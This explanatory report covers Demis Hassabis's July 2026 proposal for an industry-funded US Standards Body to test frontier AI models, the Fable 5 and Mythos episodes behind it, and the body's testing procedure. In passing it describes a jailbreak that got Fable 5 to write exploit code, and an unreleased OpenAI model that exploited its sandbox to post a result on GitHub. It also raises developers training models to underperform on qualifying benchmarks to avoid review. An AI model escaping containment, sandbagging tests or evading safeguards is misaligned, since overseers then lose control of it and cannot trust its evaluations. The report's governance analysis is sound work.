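# Demis Hassabis's July 2026 proposal for an industry-funded AGI watchdog

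## What did Hassabis propose in July 2026, and what prompted it?

Demis Hassabis is a British AI researcher who co-founded DeepMind, a London company that Google bought in 2014. By July 2026 he was chief executive of Google DeepMind, the laboratory behind Google's Gemini models, and had won a Nobel Prize for his work on proteins. On 14 July he published an essay, *A Framework for Frontier AI and the Dawning of a New Age*, proposing that the United States create an organisation, which he called a Standards Body, to test the most capable AI models before their developers release them. Three weeks later he stepped down as chief executive to become the laboratory's chairman, according to Axios' *Google DeepMind CEO Demis Hassabis is stepping aside* (2026).

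Hassabis presents the plan as preparation for artificial general intelligence (AGI). Definitions of AGI vary, but he means a system with all the cognitive capabilities of the human brain, and he thinks one is probably only a few years away. He expects its effects to be perhaps ten times those of the Industrial Revolution and to arrive ten times as fast, but he offers no calculation for these forecasts. A reader who doubts them can still find the proposal worth considering, because the first danger on his list, AI that is skilled at breaking into computer systems, concerned models that companies had already built by the summer of 2026.

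### The proposal

A board that includes independent technical experts and representatives of open-source AI would run the Standards Body, and the federal government would oversee it. The AI industry would pay most of the cost, which Hassabis expects to be substantial because the body would have to hire world-class specialists and obtain enough computing power for large-scale tests. Its staff would design the tests, use them to decide which models count as the most capable, and work with federal agencies and the US National Laboratories to examine those models for dangers such as help with cyberattacks or biological weapons. Companies would submit models voluntarily at first, but later a model would have to pass before its developer could deploy it in the US market. The body could also coordinate a slowdown among the leading laboratories if the risks became serious enough. In an interview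 for Axios' *Google DeepMind's Demis Hassabis calls for U.S.-led global AI watchdog*, Hassabis said he wanted the body to be operating within months, ideally "before year-end".

Hassabis suggests either a public-private partnership or a self-regulatory organisation, but does not choose between them. He also does not say whether Congress would have to pass a law to set the body up, although the plan has a deadline less than six months away. He told Axios that independent members should hold a majority on the board, and that they should include winners of the Turing Award, the most prestigious prize in computer science, alongside people from industry, government and open-source AI. In the essay he asks only that the board include independent experts, which would still allow an industry majority.

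Hassabis proposes that an American body come first because of the country's economic and technical position. He hopes its work will then serve as a starting point for shared international standards. He does not describe a treaty, foreign members or a procedure for other governments to join.

### FINRA in the essay, the IAEA in conversation

Hassabis names one existing institution as a model, the Financial Industry Regulatory Authority (FINRA), which regulates US brokers. FINRA is a self-regulatory organisation, meaning a private body that sets and enforces rules for its own industry under a government agency's supervision. The industry funds FINRA, and the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), the federal agency that regulates securities markets, oversees it.

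Some accounts also compare the plan to the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), an intergovernmental body that promotes peaceful nuclear energy and inspects nuclear material.

Hassabis never mentions the IAEA in the essay. The comparison comes from an August 2026 Wall Street Journal report, which the Chinese news site ifeng (凤凰网) summarised in *美媒：DeepMind CEO卸任前推动成立AI安全机构，已与美财长等讨论* (2026). People familiar with the matter told the Journal that Hassabis had likened his proposed body to the IAEA when he spoke with peers. He did not respond to a request for comment. This is a second-hand account of private remarks, and it is unclear from the summary which feature of the IAEA he had in mind. He might have meant its inspections, its worldwide membership, or its standing as a technical authority on a dangerous technology. ifeng also wrongly calls the IAEA a non-governmental watchdog, which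 makes the agency look far more like FINRA than it is.

A single government could set up a FINRA for AI to regulate companies that do business in its country, while an IAEA for AI would need many governments to accept outside inspection. Hassabis proposed the first and said he hoped for something international later.

Axios called the body a "watchdog", as did the news agency AFP in a report The Star published as *After Mythos saga, Google AI boss wants US-led global watchdog*. Hassabis does not use the word in the essay. AFP also wrote of a "new US agency", which suggests a government department, but a body modelled on FINRA would be private.

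### Mythos and the June executive order

The events behind the essay began in April 2026 with Claude Mythos Preview, a model built by Anthropic, one of Google DeepMind's chief competitors. The model was unusually good at finding flaws in software. According to Anthropic, it had already found thousands of zero-day vulnerabilities, flaws that a program's own makers do not yet know about, across critical infrastructure. Anthropic offered the model only as a restricted preview to participants in Project Glasswing, a programme for using it in cyberdefence. SiliconANGLE (2026) noted that Mythos Preview could also work out how to exploit the flaws it found, which cuts the time a hacker needs to launch an attack.

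Within days, on 7 April, US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent and Federal Reserve Chair Jerome Powell gathered the heads of large banks at the Treasury to make sure they were protecting their systems against Mythos and similar models, according to Bloomberg Government's *Bessent Urgently Summons Bank CEOs Over Anthropic’s New AI* (2026). That account relied on unnamed sources, but White House economic adviser Kevin Hassett soon confirmed the meeting on television, according to Claims Journal's *Bessent, Powell Warned Bank CEOs About Anthropic Model Risks, Sources Say* (2026). Hassett played the meeting down a little, noting that the bankers were already in town for other meetings.

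Until then the Trump administration had favoured leaving AI companies largely alone. On 2 June President Trump signed an executive order that moved some way from that position. *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (Federal Register, 2026) gave several agencies 60 days to develop a classified process for measuring the cyber abilities of AI models. The director of the National Security Agency would decide which models were capable enough to count as "covered frontier models". The agencies also had to design a voluntary scheme through which developers could give the government access to these models for up to 30 days before releasing them to other trusted partners. Trump added that nothing in this part of the order authorised a mandatory licence or permit for new models.

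Officials had fought over how far to go. SiliconANGLE, citing Politico, reported that an earlier draft called for access up to 90 days before release.

Like this order, Hassabis's plan begins with voluntary access of up to 30 days, but he counts back from the model's release, while Trump counted back from when other trusted partners receive it. The order covers only cyber abilities and assigns the work to government agencies, whereas Hassabis wants a separate body that also tests for biological and other dangers. He also wants the voluntary stage to lead to a compulsory one, which the order does not authorize.

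### The order that took Fable 5 and Mythos 5 offline

On 9 June, a week after Trump signed the order, Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5, which were the same model underneath. Fable 5 had strong safeguards and went on general sale, while Mythos 5 had fewer and went only to a small number of Glasswing partners.

Three days later, the government ordered Anthropic to cut off every foreign national's access to both models, inside or outside the United States. The order was an export control, a legal tool for keeping sensitive technology out of foreign hands, and it applied even to Anthropic's foreign employees. Anthropic explained in *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) that it had no reliable way to check users' nationality in real time, so it switched off both models for everyone.

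A jailbreak had set off the order. Jailbreaks are ways of prompting an AI model so that it gets round its own safeguards. Researchers at Amazon had found one that led Fable 5 to identify software vulnerabilities and, in one case, to write code showing how an attacker could exploit the flaw. Anthropic disputed that this was serious. In its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026), published the day of the order, it objected that the government's letter gave no details of the security concern and that officials had offered only verbal evidence. It also argued that applying the same standard to the whole industry would stop nearly all new releases. In a later comparison, it found that several weaker models could identify the same vulnerabilities and that every model it tested, including its small Claude Haiku 4.5, could reproduce the exploit code.

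Anthropic had a large commercial interest in that conclusion, and most of the public detail about the episode comes from the company. Whichever side was right about the jailbreak, Anthropic's account suggests that the process was not well run. Before the launch, Anthropic, the US government, Britain's AI Security Institute and private testers had together spent thousands of hours trying to break Fable 5's safeguards. The model had therefore been through much of the testing that Hassabis would propose a month later. But no rule tied release decisions to those tests, so a favourable result did not protect Anthropic when a new report arrived.

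To get the controls lifted, Anthropic negotiated with the government and trained an additional classifier, a smaller AI system that detects and blocks dangerous requests. Anthropic says the classifier stops the Amazon technique in more than 99% of cases, but it also refuses more harmless requests from programmers. The company also says that researchers at the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), the Commerce Department's AI testing centre, examined both the old and new safeguards and judged them extraordinarily strong. On 26 June the government let a set of US organisations use Mythos 5 again. It lifted the controls on 30 June, after 18 days, and customers regained access on 1 July.

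Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick announced that his office had worked with Anthropic "to analyze and approve Fable 5". The word "approve" was odd because an executive order four weeks earlier had disclaimed any system of permits. Axios' *Trump administration lifts restrictions on Anthropic's Fable 5* (2026) described the result as an ad hoc regulatory environment, with the government's role in judging new models still unsettled. Hassabis took a similar view, telling Axios that the episode was "a bit of a wake-up call".

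### The G7 lunch at Évian

Fable 5 and Mythos 5 were still offline on 17 June, when G7 leaders held a working lunch on AI at their summit in Évian-les-Bains, France. Trump attended with Bessent, Lutnick and Secretary of State Marco Rubio. Hassabis, Sam Altman of OpenAI and Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, were also there. According to Axios' *Trump and AI CEOs discuss global AI rules* (2026), executives from Meta, Salesforce, the French company Mistral AI and the Canadian company Cohere took part too.

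The organisers kept reporters out, but Axios' *New global order* (2026) confirmed some of the remarks. Hassabis asked for "a U.S.-led standards body" that would ideally cooperate closely with the world's democracies. He said that everyone had been talking about one, and the other speeches support this. Altman called for an international forum that would set accepted testing standards and analyse risks impartially. Amodei urged the leaders not to splinter over the release of advanced AI. The general idea therefore already had several backers a month before the essay, and Hassabis did not present it as his own.

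Chris Lehane, OpenAI's head of global affairs, gave reporters a more practical reason for the interest. He said countries and laboratories were coming together around an American-led forum for safety standards, and that standards could help countries keep their access to the most advanced models. Other governments had reason to care about access because an American order had cut off all foreign users of two such models five days earlier.

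Hassabis reused phrases from Évian in the essay, including his line that humanity stands "in the foothills of the singularity", the singularity being a supposed point at which AI transforms civilisation beyond prediction. In July he added details of how the watchdog would work. He did not mention FINRA, industry funding or tests that a model must pass before release in the remarks from the lunch that Axios published. He also widened his invitation from the democratic community, which he spoke of at Évian, to the international community as a whole.

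### OpenAI's restricted launch

The government's next intervention came before a release. On 25 June, Axios' *Trump administration asks OpenAI to limit next model release* (2026) reported that the White House offices for cybersecurity and for science and technology policy had asked OpenAI to limit its new model, GPT-5.6, to a small set of government-approved partners. Axios described it as the first time the US government had asked an American AI company to restrict a model before its launch. A source told Axios that officials stepped in because GPT-5.6 had "Mythos-like" capability, and that the administration had not become stricter in general.

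OpenAI reluctantly agreed. The next day, it announced a limited preview at the government's request in *Previewing GPT‑5.6 Sol* (2026), and wrote that such a process should not become the long-term default because it keeps the best tools from users and from the people who defend computer systems. In tests on the Chromium and Firefox browsers, GPT-5.6 Sol, the strongest version, found bugs and some of the building blocks of an attack but did not produce a complete working attack by itself. OpenAI concluded that the model fell short of the "Critical" level for cyber risk in its own safety rules. The White House wanted the restriction anyway. The classified process that Trump had ordered on 2 June was not due until August, so OpenAI and the government had no agreed way to measure how dangerous GPT-5.6 was. After negotiations and testing with the Commerce Department, OpenAI released the model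 to the public in the week before Hassabis's essay.

By then several groups were trying to write common rules. Anthropic had begun drafting a scale for the severity of jailbreaks with Amazon, Microsoft, Google and other partners. It proposed to score each jailbreak by how much ability it gives an attacker beyond existing tools, how many kinds of attack it helps with, how easy it is to turn into a real attack, and how easy it is to find. If Anthropic is right that weaker models could do the same things, the Amazon technique would have scored low on the first criterion. Stan (2026), in *US in talks with AI companies over voluntary standards for new models*, relayed a Financial Times report that government officials were also negotiating with the companies over benchmarks and timelines for new models, and over rules on who could use them in the United States and abroad.

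Other executives already wanted regulation. In early June, days before the order against Anthropic's models, Amodei had published an essay supporting a federal agency with power to vet powerful models before deployment. Hassabis instead proposed a private body, overseen by the federal government and funded mostly by the industry.

### The reasons Hassabis gives

Hassabis bases the proposal on a concern that AI is advancing faster than anyone's understanding of it. He writes that AI developers are in an intense commercial and geopolitical race, though he credits the race with rapid progress and with bringing the benefits of AI sooner. He believes researchers can solve the technical problems, but only if they have "the time and space" to do so, and he thinks neither AI researchers nor society at large is providing them.

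Hassabis argues that because nobody knows what will happen, experts disagree and the stakes are very high, the sensible course is what he calls cautious optimism. This supports care in general, but people who accept it could still prefer a government agency, stricter liability laws or a complete halt. The race to develop AI better explains his particular design. A laboratory that delays a model on its own loses ground to competitors that do not, and a requirement that applies to all of them removes most of that disadvantage. Hassabis does not make this argument himself, but it fits his wish for a body that could coordinate a slowdown among the leading laboratories, which no single company could do. The argument is weaker for competition between countries, because a foreign laboratory that does not need American customers has little reason to slow down with the rest.

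Hassabis says that cyber risks are already here and that nuclear and biological threats "may soon emerge". Further off, he expects difficulty controlling AI systems that act on their own and improve themselves, as well as problems nobody has yet identified.

In the interview, Hassabis called the cyber risks of 2026 "warning shots" and said that within 18 months, or by about January 2028, open models beyond any government's control could have the same capabilities, along with far more serious biological and nuclear ones. An open model, more precisely called an open-weight model, is one whose parameters anyone can download and run. Once copies are in circulation, neither the developer nor a regulator can recall them, and users can remove the safeguards. Hassabis also stressed to Axios that he expected risks from the more powerful proprietary models that the major laboratories would build next,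 not only from open models.

The 18-month figure is Hassabis's own forecast of what could happen. Some evidence supported the cyber part when he made it. At the end of June, Axios reported that Chinese developers were getting closer to a competitor for Mythos and were already releasing open-weight models that rivalled Claude Opus 4.8, a less capable Anthropic model then still in use. If open models kept following the leaders at that distance, one with the abilities of Mythos by early 2028 would not be very surprising. Hassabis gave no comparable evidence for the biological and nuclear part, and in the essay he says only that such threats may emerge soon.

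A body that opened at the end of 2026 would also have only about a year before the date Hassabis forecast. In that time it would have to hire staff, build tests, show that they work on voluntarily submitted models, and secure the power to make testing compulsory. Even then, its power would apply only to the US market. Hassabis wants the rules to cover frontier models from every country, including open ones, but a developer abroad could still publish a model's parameters without submitting it for US testing.

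## How would the Standards Body test and clear a new model?

Hassabis describes the testing procedure in a few paragraphs of his essay. He leaves much of the detail for the Standards Body to decide, as expected in a short essay, but he also does not say who would make several of the most important decisions.

### Which models would need review

The Standards Body would choose benchmarks, which are standard sets of tasks with a scoring method, and set threshold scores on them. A model that reached the thresholds would be Frontier-class. Hassabis names no benchmarks and does not say whether a model has to reach every threshold or only one, so it is unclear whether a model that is outstanding at finding software flaws but mediocre at biology would qualify. He also does not say who would run the benchmarks. The body would have to trust developers' results if developers ran them, while developers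 would have to submit a model before knowing whether submission was required if the body ran them. Under President Trump's June executive order, developers can ask the government whether a model is covered, as the law firm Taft explains in *President Trump Signs Executive Order Seeking Government Review of AI Models*.

Models below the thresholds would be exempt, whoever built them. Hassabis gives models from startups and universities as examples, but a startup with a Frontier-class model would have to follow the same process as Google. Google would not have to submit its weaker models.

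Some existing rules instead use the amount of computation that went into training a model. They count floating-point operations, or FLOPs, which are single steps of arithmetic. By a common rule of thumb, training takes about six operations per parameter for every token, a word or piece of a word, in the training text. A model with 500 billion parameters and 35 trillion tokens of training text would therefore need about

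6 × (5 × 10¹¹) × (3.5 × 10¹³) ≈ 1.05 × 10²⁶ operations,

which is just over the 10²⁶ threshold found in several regulations. A developer can do this calculation before training starts, and nobody has to design a test first.

Regulators care about what a model can do, but computation only measures what went into it. Google proposed a body similar to Hassabis's a month before his essay, and its white paper, *A Pragmatic Approach to AI Governance in America* (Google, 2026), calls a bare FLOP count both too broad and too narrow. Kent Walker, Google's president of global affairs, gave one reason on the podcast *Scaling Laws* (Frazier and Walker, 2026): smaller models are becoming more capable, so a dangerous one could stay below the threshold. Hassabis agrees and wants to stop judging models by training computation, according to InternetUA's *Контроль за найпотужнішим ШІ* (2026), a Ukrainian report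 that draws on his interview with The Economist.

Nobody can apply a capability threshold until a model exists, and the model's score depends partly on the tools and time that testers allow it. A developer could also train a model to do badly on the qualifying benchmarks to avoid review. Hassabis expects developers to want to qualify. He told Axios that Frontier Lab status would be "a pretty nice, prestige kind of asset to have". That seems plausible for a startup seeking investors, but less so for a company that is already famous or a foreign developer that would rather keep its model away from American testers.

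One compromise is to start with a computation threshold and switch to a capability standard later. Google suggests using 10²⁶ operations while experts develop that standard. Thomas (2026), in *Designing a FINRA for Frontier AI*, recommends the same starting point and notes that only a handful of models on the market exceeded it in July 2026. Hassabis would have the Standards Body control the threshold, but Thomas would give that job to the supervising government agency, because established companies could gain by setting it in their own favor.

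Hassabis also wants the body to update the benchmarks regularly to keep pace with AI's capabilities, but he does not specify whether the threshold should rise with the best models or mark a fixed level of danger. If it rises with the best models, only a few models will be Frontier-class at any time, and the body can review them all thoroughly. But a model as good at hacking as Claude Mythos Preview might then fall below the threshold by 2028 and escape review, although a criminal could still do much the same things with it. Hassabis warned Axios about an open-weight model with those abilities. If the threshold is fixed, such a model would still need review, but the number of Frontier-class models would grow each year and eventually include some from startups and universities. Google has proposed a fixed standard, based on whether a model can meaningfully help with cyberattacks or give expert-level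 help in making chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear tools that threaten the public.

### What a Frontier Lab would be asked to do

Hassabis wants Frontier Labs to publish technically detailed model cards, which describe a model's abilities and limits. He also asks them to maintain strong internal cybersecurity, vet key staff and put enough money and people into safety and security research. These practices could prevent harm that no test of a finished model would catch. For example, someone who stole a model's parameters could run it without the safeguards that testers had approved.

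At first the body would only encourage labs to adopt these practices. In the later, compulsory stage, Hassabis would require models to pass the assessment, but he does not mention the practices again, so a company with poor security could apparently still get its model cleared.

Google's white paper puts more weight on how companies behave. Each developer of a frontier model would publish its own safety framework, setting out levels of risk and the precautions for each. Before releasing a materially new model, the developer would confirm that it had followed the framework, and independent auditors could check this once a year. But because each company writes its own rules, it could pass the audit with lax ones. Google would add audits of the models themselves once standards exist, while Hassabis wants to start testing models straight away.

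### The 30 days before release

In the voluntary stage, a Frontier Lab would share its model with the Standards Body "up to 30 days before release". Thirty days is the maximum, so a lab could share its model a week before launch and still follow the plan. Some journalists have described the period as firmer than it is. Kahn (2026) wrote "at least 30 days" in *A FINRA for AI?*, and InternetUA reported roughly 30 days. Developers have a commercial reason to keep the period short. Industry representatives objected that the 90 days requested in a draft of Trump's June order would slow product releases, according to EDUCAUSE's *President Trump Signs Executive Order on AI Innovation and Cybersecurity*.

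Hassabis does not explain what sharing a model involves. A lab could give testers the model's parameters, or only let them query the model on the lab's computers. It could share the version customers will use or one without safeguards. Testers who see only the version with safeguards may learn little about what someone could do after stealing or jailbreaking the model.

Before Trump signed the June order, Google, Microsoft and xAI had joined OpenAI and Anthropic in voluntarily letting the Commerce Department test their models before release, as The Next Web reported. The arrangement had no legal basis, and the office running it had fewer than 200 staff. Because this testing was already happening, the first stage of Hassabis's plan would mainly add industry money, a common set of tests and the prospect of a compulsory stage.

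It would also let the companies control access to their models. In *The U.S. Is About to Design an AI Regulator*, Nguyen, Tabassi and Duffy point out that companies currently grant access one release at a time, under non-disclosure agreements. They want each company to sign a multi-year agreement that ties its funding to access, so that it cannot quietly withdraw either.

They would also include systems that companies use internally and never release, which Hassabis's review would miss because it begins only when a developer plans a release. This gap is serious because a model can cause trouble during development. In July 2026 OpenAI described a powerful unreleased model that it had placed in a sandbox, a computing environment cut off from the wider internet. Kahn reports that the model spent an hour finding and exploiting flaws in the sandbox to post a result on the code-sharing site GitHub.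 OpenAI paused its deployment and built new safeguards. Under Hassabis's plan, the Standards Body might not have seen this model until long afterwards.

### What the tests would cover

Hassabis asks for rigorous scientific tests of what a model can do in cybersecurity, biological threats and "other high-risk domains". The last category presumably includes nuclear risk, which he names elsewhere in the essay but does not list among the tests. In areas that bear on national security, the Standards Body would work with federal agencies and the US National Laboratories. Some of these government-run research centres have the secure buildings and staff with security clearances needed to handle information about weapons.

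A second group of tests would examine how a model behaves as an agent, carrying out a task over many steps with little supervision. Testers could look for deception and attempts to bypass safety guardrails. The body would need both kinds of test, because a model that does well on these could still be dangerous in the hands of a criminal whose instructions it may follow, and a model with modest abilities could still deceive its users.

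Hassabis would also use the assessments to check for certain practices, such as putting invisible digital watermarks in AI-generated images and having models write out their reasoning in words people can read. Readable reasoning would help with the other tests, because testers could look for plans to deceive as well as deception itself. Watermarks help people recognise fake pictures, but they have little to do with whether a model could hack into a power station. Hassabis does not say whether an otherwise safe model could fail for lacking watermarks.

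Hassabis's list does not explicitly include resistance to jailbreaks. The guardrail tests he describes concern what an AI agent tries to do. But a jailbreak set off the order against Fable 5 and Mythos 5, so a body meant to replace such improvised decisions would surely have to test for jailbreaks too.

Another difficulty is that some results of national security testing would be secret. If a National Laboratory found that a model could help with a step in making a weapon, the developer would need to know enough to fix the problem, but a detailed explanation could itself be dangerous. Nguyen and colleagues suggest deciding in advance on three levels of disclosure: ratings for the public, confidential findings for the developer and classified details for officials. Without something like this, a developer could be as poorly informed as Anthropic said it was in June.

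### How the tests would change

Hassabis wants the body to update its tests regularly, "perhaps quarterly to start", and to retire benchmarks that have become outdated or saturated. A benchmark is saturated when the best models all score close to the maximum, so it no longer distinguishes between them. Three months is a short time to design a test and check that it works, but a competitor could release a stronger model in that time, so a slower schedule would risk letting the tests fall behind. Hassabis does not say which version of the tests would apply to a model submitted just before a change, or whether a developer would have to resubmit a model after updating it.

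At first the body would write the tests in consultation with Frontier Labs, which have much of the necessary expertise. Later, once it had enough expertise of its own, it would write held-out tests and keep them secret from developers. Hassabis wants these to prevent overfitting, in which a model learns to do well on particular test questions without having the quality they are meant to measure. The risk grows when a model must pass a test before it can go on sale. Elham Tabassi, a former chief AI adviser at the US National Institute of Standards and Technology, argued in *Lawfare Daily* (Klonick, Nguyen and colleagues, 2026) that developers start training models to do well on a benchmark as soon as passing it becomes a requirement.

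Hassabis writes that compulsory testing could "quickly follow" once the tests are shown to work, but that the body should "eventually" write its own held-out tests. For a while, companies might therefore have to pass tests that they had helped to write. Hassabis could avoid this by requiring held-out tests to be in place before testing becomes compulsory.

Hassabis also wants the body to work with the government to encourage outside auditors, who would help with assessments and new benchmarks. The auditors could add staff and a second opinion, but he does not say who would choose them or whose judgement would prevail if they disagreed with the body.

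### An invented model goes through the process

The calendar below follows Alder 4, an imaginary model from an imaginary company called Fenwick AI, during the compulsory stage. Hassabis gives the 30-day maximum and the general steps, and the details marked as invented show how they might fit together.

| Day | What happens | Where it comes from |
|---|---|---|
| Before day 1 | Fenwick runs the qualifying benchmarks, and Alder 4 reaches the threshold for cyber ability. | Hassabis proposes thresholds. The result, and Fenwick running the benchmarks itself, are invented. |
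| 1 | Fenwick shares Alder 4 with the Standards Body and plans to release it on day 31. | Hassabis's maximum of 30 days |
| 2–4 | Staff install the model and check that they have the access they need. | Invented |
| 5–16 | The body tests cyber abilities, deception and attempts to bypass guardrails. A National Laboratory helps with the biological tests. | Hassabis's list of tests, with invented dates |
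| 17 | Testers find a jailbreak that gets Alder 4 to write working attack code. | Invented |
| 18–24 | Fenwick trains a classifier to block the technique. | Invented, but similar to Anthropic's repair of Fable 5 |
| 25–29 | Testers try the jailbreak again, and the classifier stops 97 of 100 attempts. | Invented |
| 30 | The body decides whether Alder 4 passes. | Hassabis requires a pass but does not define one. |
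| 31 | Fenwick releases the model if it has passed. | Hassabis's rule for the US market |
| 45 | A researcher finds another serious jailbreak, and Fenwick and the body work on a repair. | Hassabis proposes this cooperation. The date and the flaw are invented. |

The first round of testing takes only 12 of the 30 days, because the repair and the second round must fit into the same period. If Fenwick had needed two weeks to train the classifier, the body would have had to decide without retesting, or the company would have had to delay the launch. Hassabis does not say what happens when testers run out of time. Letting the model go on sale would reward companies for submitting late, while holding it back would let a slow or understaffed body block products for months.

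The decision on day 30 is harder still, because an attacker who keeps trying can get past a classifier that stops 97% of attempts. If each attempt has an independent 3% chance of success, the chance that at least one of 23 attempts succeeds is 1 − 0.97²³, or about 50%. With a classifier that stopped 99%, the attacker would need 69 attempts for the same chance. That classifier might be enough if Fenwick could spot and suspend the attacker's account after ten attempts, but it would fall far short if the attacker could open new accounts freely. The body therefore has to judge how Fenwick will run the model as well as the model itself.

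A rule that fails every model with dangerous abilities would not work either. Alder 4 needs review because it is good at cyber tasks, and such a rule might fail it for that same ability. A pass presumably means that the safeguards are good enough for the people who will have access. A sensible body could have approved Fable 5 for general customers and the less protected Mythos 5 for selected partners, while refusing to let Anthropic sell Mythos 5 to everyone. Hassabis writes about models passing but does not say whether a pass could come with such conditions.

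Hassabis describes no way for Fenwick to appeal if the body fails Alder 4. Thomas found that the proposals he reviewed also did not explain who would check compliance or what would happen when a developer contested a finding. He suggests that the two sides first try to agree on a fix. If they could not, the developer could appeal a formal decision to the body's board, then to the supervising agency and finally to a federal court. Google's white paper would let companies respond to an audit and propose corrections before the auditor finalises the report. Both ideas would be fairer to developers, but neither would be quick, and a model may be out of date after a three-month appeal.

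Tabassi warned that announcing a pass could also cause trouble, because the public takes it to mean that the model is safe. Nguyen and colleagues want any new body to state plainly that its early results carry only provisional confidence. The body could get this wording right from its first day, but whether tests of this kind could reliably show that a model is dangerous is a larger problem.

The second jailbreak, on day 45, falls under the last step of the procedure, in which Hassabis asks labs to work with the Standards Body to fix critical vulnerabilities found after release. He sets no deadline for a repair, does not say who decides that a flaw is critical, and gives the body no explicit power to withdraw a model. Fenwick can install a new classifier for everyone at once if Alder 4 runs only on the company's computers, but if the model is open-weight, people who have downloaded it can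 ignore the repair. The review before release therefore matters far more for an open-weight model, yet Hassabis would apply the same procedure to both kinds.

### From voluntary review to a required pass

During the voluntary stage, Fenwick could release Alder 4 on day 31 whatever the testers found, or not submit the model at all. Under Hassabis's plan, that would change once the assessment was shown to be "effective and robust". He does not say who would judge this or what evidence they would need. The body's board could decide, but companies with seats on it might prefer to wait. The supervising agency or Congress could decide instead, and either might act for political reasons.

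The voluntary stage may not produce very good evidence, because companies would choose which models to submit and how much access to give. A long run of passes could mean that the models were safe or that the tests were weak. The body could learn more by checking whether its testers can find dangerous abilities already known to exist in a model, or by having separate teams test the same model and comparing their results. Hassabis does not propose such trials, but his plan does not rule them out.

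Yoshua Bengio, a deep learning pioneer and scientific director of the AI safety organisation LawZero, accepts the pragmatic argument for this part of the plan but insists on "a clear and precise roadmap" from the voluntary system to a mandatory one, Kahn reports. He also wants independent auditors to check whether companies have met the body's standards. He is right to ask for a roadmap, because Hassabis says only that a mandatory system "could quickly follow", without setting a date or saying who would decide. Amodei would avoid this problem by giving his proposed federal agency the power to block releases from its first day, as Axios' *Behind the Curtain* (2026) explains.

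The pragmatic case rests largely on what Washington would accept. The Trump administration had repeatedly ruled out licensing AI, and Kahn argues that a body at arm's length from government, voluntary at first and funded by industry, may be the kind of plan most likely to win Trump's approval. *Trump’s FINRA for AI sounds odd* (2026), a Washington Examiner opinion article, adds that frontier AI moves faster than conventional federal rulemaking. A voluntary body could also begin work sooner, whereas Thomas thinks binding rules would need an act of Congress.

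Starting with voluntary testing also has a technical advantage. If the first tests are poor, the body can correct them before they keep a harmless model off the market or give a dangerous one an official pass. This is a good argument for a trial period, but it does not explain why the trial should have no end date. Hassabis could keep the voluntary start and still meet most of Bengio's objection by specifying who will decide what follows the trial, what evidence they must consider and when they must decide.

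Companies may also feel less free to refuse than the word "voluntary" suggests. Vinh Nguyen, a former chief AI officer of the National Security Agency, said on *Lawfare Daily* that many people in the industry would call the government's existing voluntary evaluations mandatory. Axios reported that OpenAI agreed to restrict GPT-5.6 hoping to avoid what had happened to Anthropic. Fear of another sudden order could persuade companies to submit their models, but that fear would be a poor substitute for a rule because it depends on how the administration in office behaves.

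Even a compulsory system would not cover models unavailable in the United States. Kahn notes that a government could still develop a powerful model for its military, and that such a model could endanger people everywhere.

### The slowdown clause

Hassabis also writes that the framework could be "ratcheted up" if the situation were serious enough, including by "coordinating a slowdown in development among the Frontier Labs if deemed necessary". He does not say who would decide that a slowdown was necessary, and the wording could fit the body's board, the supervising agency, the president or the labs themselves. "Coordinating" also suggests helping companies carry out an agreement, which is a weaker power than ordering them to slow down.

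The clause concerns development, while every other step in the procedure concerns release. A company could delay a launch and keep training stronger models in private, so a real slowdown would need limits on something like the computing power used for training or the use of AI systems to do AI research. The Standards Body could not check compliance with those limits through the 30-day reviews, because they cover models that are nearly ready for sale. It would need regular reports from inside the laboratories, and probably inspections, neither of which Hassabis proposes.

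Competition law is another obstacle, since rival companies that agree to hold back their products may be breaking it. Thomas wants Congress to create an exception for coordination on safety. Hassabis does not discuss the law, nor does he say what danger would justify a slowdown, how long it could last or how it would end. Companies would have reason to settle those points before an emergency, because the leading laboratory will not want to stop without knowing when it can start again, and its rivals may welcome a slowdown for reasons that have little to do with safety.

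## How does the plan differ from what Hassabis called for earlier?

For nearly three years before the essay, Hassabis had called for international institutions to deal with advanced AI, naming the United Nations' climate panel, the physics laboratory CERN and the IAEA as models. Governments from many countries belong to each of these and pay most of the cost. The Standards Body would instead start in one country with mostly private money.

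### A climate panel for AI

In October 2023 Hassabis said that the world should take the risks of AI as seriously as climate change. He wanted an international body like the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC) and CERN, according to IBTimes UK's *Google DeepMind Chief Believes AI Risk Is Similar To Climate Crisis*. Eric Schmidt, a former Google executive, and Mustafa Suleyman, who founded DeepMind with Hassabis, had already argued for an AI version of the IPCC.

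The IPCC's authors are volunteer scientists who review published research and report on how the climate is changing, what is likely to happen next and how confident anyone can be about it. Governments approve the summaries. The panel does no original research and cannot make a country cut its emissions. Press accounts of the interview blurred the difference between assessing evidence and regulating. IBTimes UK wrote of a body for the "regulation" of AI, and Das (2023), in *Google UK’s Head of AI thinks it is an existential threat*, described an independent governing body.

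A panel that worked like the IPCC could not test or delay a new model. It could tell governments where experts agree and how strong the evidence is for each danger, which would have been useful. In Perrigo's (2025) interview, *Google DeepMind CEO Demis Hassabis on AI in the Military*, Hassabis noted that Turing Award winners disagreed about whether AI systems would seek power or escape human control. He concluded that nobody yet knew enough to quantify the risk.

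### A CERN for AGI, with an agency to watch other projects

Hassabis had a more ambitious plan by February 2025. Speaking with Dario Amodei in Paris that month, during the week of an international AI summit, he said he hoped for a "CERN for AGI", an international collaboration on the last few steps towards building the first AGI systems. The newsletter A Letter a Day published the transcript.

CERN is a laboratory near Geneva that European governments founded in 1954. Its member states share the cost of particle accelerators that few of them could afford alone, and physicists from around the world use them. CERN sets no safety rules for other laboratories. An AI version would have built the technology itself, with researchers from rival companies and countries working on one project. Others besides Hassabis supported the idea, which Chatham House, a London policy institute, called an increasingly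 prominent proposal among some academics and policymakers.

A shared laboratory would do little good if a competitor outside it kept racing. In the same conversation, Hassabis also called for an equivalent of the IAEA to monitor both "sensible projects and those that are more risk-taking". He added that the ideal governing body would be something like the United Nations, but that this did not seem very possible given geopolitics.

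The United States and Britain refused to sign the summit's statement on AI safety, which critics had already faulted for lacking enforceable commitments. In Axios' *Google's Hassabis warns of AI race's hazards* (2025), Hassabis said rules for AI had "to be international", because otherwise nations would compete with one another. He had no specific method for getting countries to agree, but said governments, companies, academics and civil society would all have to take part.

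### International standards and doubts about cooperation

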